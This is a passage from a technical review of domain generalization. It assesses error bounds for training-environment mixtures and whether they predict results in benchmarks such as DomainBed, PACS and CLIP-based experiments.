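2. (1 + ks) × 2W × the largest difference between an environment's gradient and the average gradient, where no parameter exceeds W in size.
3. (1 + ks) × the largest difference between an environment's average of Y² and the overall average.

The second term takes the largest difference over all permitted parameters, because the argument follows a path from zero to the chosen parameters. This makes the bound very loose. In the gene example without label noise, θ = 1 has risk 1 in both environments, but if θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the bound for mixtures is 1 + 36 + 1.5 = 38.5.

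Bellot and van der Schaar conclude that if the gradients are equal at the trained solution, the risk in every affine combination is at most the average training risk. This does not follow, because the theorem requires similar gradients everywhere and also includes the third term. The gene example with extra label noise is a counterexample. The gradients are equal at θ = 1 and the average risk is 2, but the risk in the second training environment is 3.

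The training method may still be useful. In a test on chest X-rays, most pneumonia cases in both training environments came from one hospital source, and most in the test environment came from another. Test accuracy was 63.1% for gradient matching, 57.7% for REx, 53.0% for Group DRO and 52.7% for ERM. Guessing would give about 50%. On recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease, gradient matching reached 72.4%, REx 72.5% and ERM 62.8%.

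### Smooth labelling rules

Another approach restricts the labelling rule instead of how environments differ. A guarantee can then cover inputs that never occur in training, such as c in the three-input example, if the inputs are numbers and the rule is smooth enough that its values in one region constrain its values in another. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic rules, which have a convergent power series around every point of a region that includes complex numbers. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and the target can have any distribution inside a larger box. The paper gives a sufficient condition that links the smoothness of the rule to the size of the box and to how fast the error shrinks.

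Small errors can grow quickly outside the training region, even for very smooth rules. Suppose the true rule and the predictor are both polynomials of degree five in one input, and they differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1. At 1.5 they can differ by up to about 0.06. If both have degree ten, they can differ there by up to about 7.6.

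## Do the bounds predict what happens in experiments?

An upper bound on error can be correct but of little practical use. Researchers can check whether the bound for a real network is below the error rate of random guessing, whether its terms rank models or targets correctly, and whether methods that reduce those terms also reduce error. A bound can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, adding 1 to every model's true error rate gives a valid bound that ranks the models perfectly but is never below 100%.

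### Bounds on real networks are often above chance

If the classes are equally common, guessing is wrong 90% of the time on the ten digits, 86% on the seven classes of PACS and 80% on the five classes of VLCS. If one of the permitted classifiers can tell training images from target images with 96% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.92. The bound then exceeds the error rate of guessing on all three datasets, even before we add the training error or λ. Photographs and sketches are probably at least that easy to tell apart.

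In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab measured the terms of the bound on about 12,000 networks. For each choice of training environments in rotated digits, VLCS and PACS, they trained 100 networks with random settings, using ERM on the pooled data. They computed the distances on the networks' features with half of the target data and measured target error on the other half. λ was mostly small, but the bounds were loose because the distances were large.

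A classifier may be able to separate the environments using a feature that the trained predictor ignores, such as the manufacturer's mark on medical scans. The distance is then close to 1 even if the predictor makes no errors.

Small samples are not the main obstacle. When the target has the same distribution as the training data, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives informative, computable bounds for ordinary trained networks. Hoeffding's inequality shows that fresh labelled examples from the training environments give precise estimates of the risks in those environments.

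Sometimes a user can show that a bound based on total variation will be high without estimating the distance. The total variation distance between two environments is at least the difference between any classifier's error rates on them. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) uses this fact to compare real images with artificial ones. The same fact applies to the coloured digits of Krueger and colleagues, where ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing, so the total variation between the pooled training data and the test environment must be at least about 0.70. The exact value is 0.75 if the two training environments are the same size, because colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images and 10% of the test images. The high bound is justified here because the network does fail in the test environment.

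Unlabelled target inputs make tighter bounds possible. One approach fixes the trained network and searches for a second classifier that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees as much as possible on the target. The network's target error is at most its training error plus the difference between the two disagreement rates, provided that the true labelling rule does not produce a larger difference. Because only one of the two classifiers varies, this difference can be much smaller than D. *ODD* (2025) compares two bounds of this type, Dis² and ODD, with the true accuracy of trained networks. The user sets the failure rate allowed for a bound, and the observed rate stayed within that limit at most settings, although ODD exceeded it at a few. Both bounds rely on an assumption about the target's labels that nobody can check without those labels.

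### When only group proportions change

The theory is most precise when the target contains the same groups as the training data in different proportions. The target is then an exact mixture of the groups, so the identity for mixtures gives its risk without a distance term.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies this case with networks pretrained on many tables of data. These networks predict the label of a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the user's table. In a simulation, two large groups each supplied 45% of the labelled rows and two small groups each supplied 5%, while the test data contained all four groups equally. The network was about 66% accurate on average but about 31% accurate on the worst group.

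Suppose its accuracy is 98% in both large groups and 34% in both small ones. Its overall accuracy is then 91.6% on the training mixture and 66% on the test mixture. A user who checks only the pooled accuracy would miss the low accuracy in the small groups. Checking each group would reveal it and give an upper bound on the error for every mixture of the groups, though here that bound is 66%, the error rate in the small groups.

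Much of the failure seems to come from the network relying on labelled rows from the wrong groups. For a typical test row from a large group, the network put 97% of its weight on labelled rows from the same group, but for one from a small group it put 23%. Kim and colleagues raised the 23% to 56% by retraining 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the network, using Group DRO on groups found by clustering. The method also substantially raised average worst-group accuracy across five real datasets.

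Robust training does not always help this much. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) describes a simulation in which a small group makes up 5% of the training data and 20% of the test data. Two robust methods could improve results for the worst group, but doing so worsened overall performance. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting the training examples did no better than ERM on most real datasets.

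The identity for mixtures does not apply to ranking measures such as the C-index and AUC. The survival study uses the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses AUC and finds that ERM's AUC falls by 0.10 to 0.25 when a feature that was correlated with the label in training no longer is in testing.

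### Training error ranks models better than the full bound

Vedantam and colleagues also tested whether the bound can identify which networks will do well on a given target. For each target, they calculated the rank correlation between each quantity and the networks' target errors, then averaged over targets. A correlation of 1 means the two orders agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table includes results from the paper's appendix. The distance D is averaged over the training environments.

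| Quantity | Target data needed | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment error + D + λ | Inputs and labels | 0.50 |
| Training-environment error + D | Inputs | 0.14 |
| D alone | Inputs | 0.06 |
| Training-environment error alone | None | 0.71 |
| Entropy of predictions on the target | Inputs | 0.73 |
| Similarity of Fisher information | Inputs | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Inputs | 0.42 |
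| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Inputs | 0.28 |

The bound's first term, the error on held-out data from the training environments, ranks networks better than the full bound does, even though the full bound also uses target labels to calculate λ. Adding the distance D makes the ranking worse because D varies between networks in ways that have little to do with their target errors. Suppose one network has a training-environment error of 0.05 and a distance of 0.9, and another has 0.10 and 0.7. The sum of the two terms is lower for the second network, but the first may well do better on the target.

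The distance does provide some information. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted separate weights for the training error and the distance on each target, the correlation rose from 0.71 to between 0.75 and 0.77. But fitting those weights requires known target errors. With one set of weights for all targets, the correlation was only about 0.35.

Measurement noise explains part of the weak result for D. On rotated digits, the mean estimate of D was only two to three times the standard deviation. However, the mean for the simpler H-divergence was 22 times its standard deviation, and H-divergence still had a correlation of only about 0.05 with target error.

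The best single measure, entropy, is low when a network makes confident predictions. With two classes, it is 0.06 for probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.67 for 60% and 40%. Its advantage over training error comes entirely from rotated digits, where its correlation is 0.85, compared with 0.74 for training error. Training error is the better predictor on VLCS and PACS. Sensitivity to small input changes is even less consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on rotated digits and about zero on the other two datasets. Neither entropy nor sensitivity comes with a theorem that limits the target error.

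### Similar targets are easier, but not because they are mixtures

A bound could rank networks badly and still predict which targets are hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues provide some evidence by varying the target and the amount of training data. In one experiment, they trained small networks to tell birds from cats in photographs rotated by 0° and 60°, then tested them on photographs rotated by 30° to 150°. Error fell with more training data when the shift was small, but stayed high and sometimes rose again when the shift was large. Networks trained on sharp and slightly blurred photographs behaved similarly when tested on heavier blur.

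Other datasets gave mixed results. When the training digits were rotated by 0° and 30°, more data reduced error at every test angle, but error levelled off at a higher value for larger angles. On PACS, networks trained on paintings and sketches improved quickly on cartoons. Networks improved much less on other targets in PACS and DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles of image. For networks trained on one standard image collection and tested on another with the same ten classes, more data helped steadily.

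Zhang, Luo and colleagues interpret these trends using their theorem about targets inside and outside the hull. But a mixture of photographs rotated by 0° and 60° contains only images at those two angles, so a target of photographs rotated by 30° is outside the hull. If a classifier can recognise the angle, the 30° target is almost as far from the hull in total variation as the 150° target. The experiment therefore varies how similar the target is to the training data, while every intermediate or larger angle stays outside the hull. One could test hull membership directly by changing only the proportions of 0° and 60° photographs in the target.

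The same problem affects their suggestion that augmentation and pretraining help by enlarging the hull. The augmentation consisted of random crops, flips and padding, and the pretraining used ordinary photographs, so neither supplied photographs rotated by 135°. Both reduced error at that angle with enough data, though after pretraining the error still rose as the rotated training set grew. More likely, the networks learned features that depend less on exact position and orientation.

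In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on digits rotated by five of the angles 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, and tested them on the sixth. ERM was about 99% accurate on the four middle angles, 95.9% at 0° and 96.4% at 75°. Zhang, Luo and colleagues show the same pattern for ten training methods. The nearest training angle is always 15° away, so distance to the nearest training environment cannot explain the difference.

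Hull distance might explain this pattern. People write with different slants, so the distributions of digits at neighbouring angles overlap. A mixture of the angles on either side may therefore be closer to a middle angle than any single environment is, as in the earlier example with normal distributions. But a network whose output changes smoothly with angle would produce the same pattern, and accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

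*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* tests a related ranking, using generators that add artificial images to the training data. One term in its bound is at least twice the product of the artificial data's share of the training weight and the largest gap between any one classifier's error rates on real and artificial images. On five of six datasets, generators with larger gaps tended to bring smaller gains. This fits the bound, though a larger gap does not have to reduce the gain.

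### Reducing the terms has seldom reduced error

Alignment methods aim to reduce the spread between training environments. In the studies by Albuquerque, Sicilia, Wang and their colleagues, alignment gave modest gains on some targets and none on others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods under equal conditions in DomainBed. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and target, and repeated the study three times. The 2021 version covers 14 methods, seven datasets and 58,000 networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, and no improvement was statistically significant.

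The table gives accuracy in per cent from the 2020 version, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments. The last column is the average accuracy over these five datasets and two digit datasets. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across environments, and the MMD method reduces the kernel distance between the feature distributions of different environments.

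| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Wildlife cameras | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

DANN does worse than ERM on PACS here, whereas Sicilia and colleagues found gains of two to three points with smaller networks. Larger networks and more augmentation may already provide the benefit that alignment gave in their experiments. Most of these targets are new styles or locations outside the hull, so Group DRO's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

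The choice of settings mattered more than the method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used target data to choose the settings, ERM's average accuracy rose by about two points. Target data would not normally be available for this, but the gain shows that the training environments are an imperfect guide to which network will do best.

These results do not contradict the theorems, since reducing an upper bound need not reduce the error. The benchmark also did not measure how far each method reduced the distances, or whether it raised λ. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* similarly found that eight domain generalization methods gave no significant gains over ERM on real medical images. Some did help when the researchers introduced realistic confounding or sampling bias. These methods may therefore be more useful when a user knows what kind of shift to expect.

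### Pretraining blurs the set of training environments

Most current methods start from a network already trained on a large web dataset. CLIP, a common choice, learns to match images with their captions. Users can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without further training.

It is then unclear which distributions count as training environments. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) searched a pretraining collection of 400 million images for pictures similar to the PACS targets and found exact copies of some targets. They also report that each target was closer to the pictures found for it than to the official training environments. This comparison is somewhat unfair because they selected those pictures for their similarity, but the copies show that the targets were not entirely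 unseen.

Adding the pretraining collection to the list of environments does not restore the guarantee. If sketches make up 1% of the collection, the average error over the collection can be low even if the error on sketches is high. Treating sketches as a separate environment would help, but the identity for mixtures uses the final network's classification error on them. Pretraining does not establish that error, because it uses a different loss and later training changes the network.

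Later training can even make the network worse. Teterwak and colleagues tested a version of CLIP on five DomainBed datasets and grouped the target images by how well the pretrained network matched each one to its correct label. The CLIPood method keeps the network's outputs close to those of the pretrained network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training after pretraining | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images | All images |
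|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Target data included | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

ERM on the official training environments lowered accuracy by six points, and alignment with CORAL did not help. Some of the difference between the first two columns is expected, since an image that the pretrained network matches to its correct label is likely to be one that it already classifies correctly. But training on other environments did little to improve accuracy on the poorly matched images. Similarity to pretraining images predicted accuracy less well, and on VLCS the more similar images had slightly lower accuracy. This again suggests that accuracy depends more on how a network relates inputs to labels than on how familiar the inputs look.

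Pretraining helps less with photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. CLIP was 33.2% accurate on them without further training, CLIPood reached 58.5%, and training that included the target location reached 92.4%. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) also reports about 60% accuracy for fully retrained networks under large shifts. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks have too few classes and images to test such networks properly, and builds a new one from ImageNet and its variants. Those images are also widely available online, so a larger benchmark does not ensure that the target is unseen.
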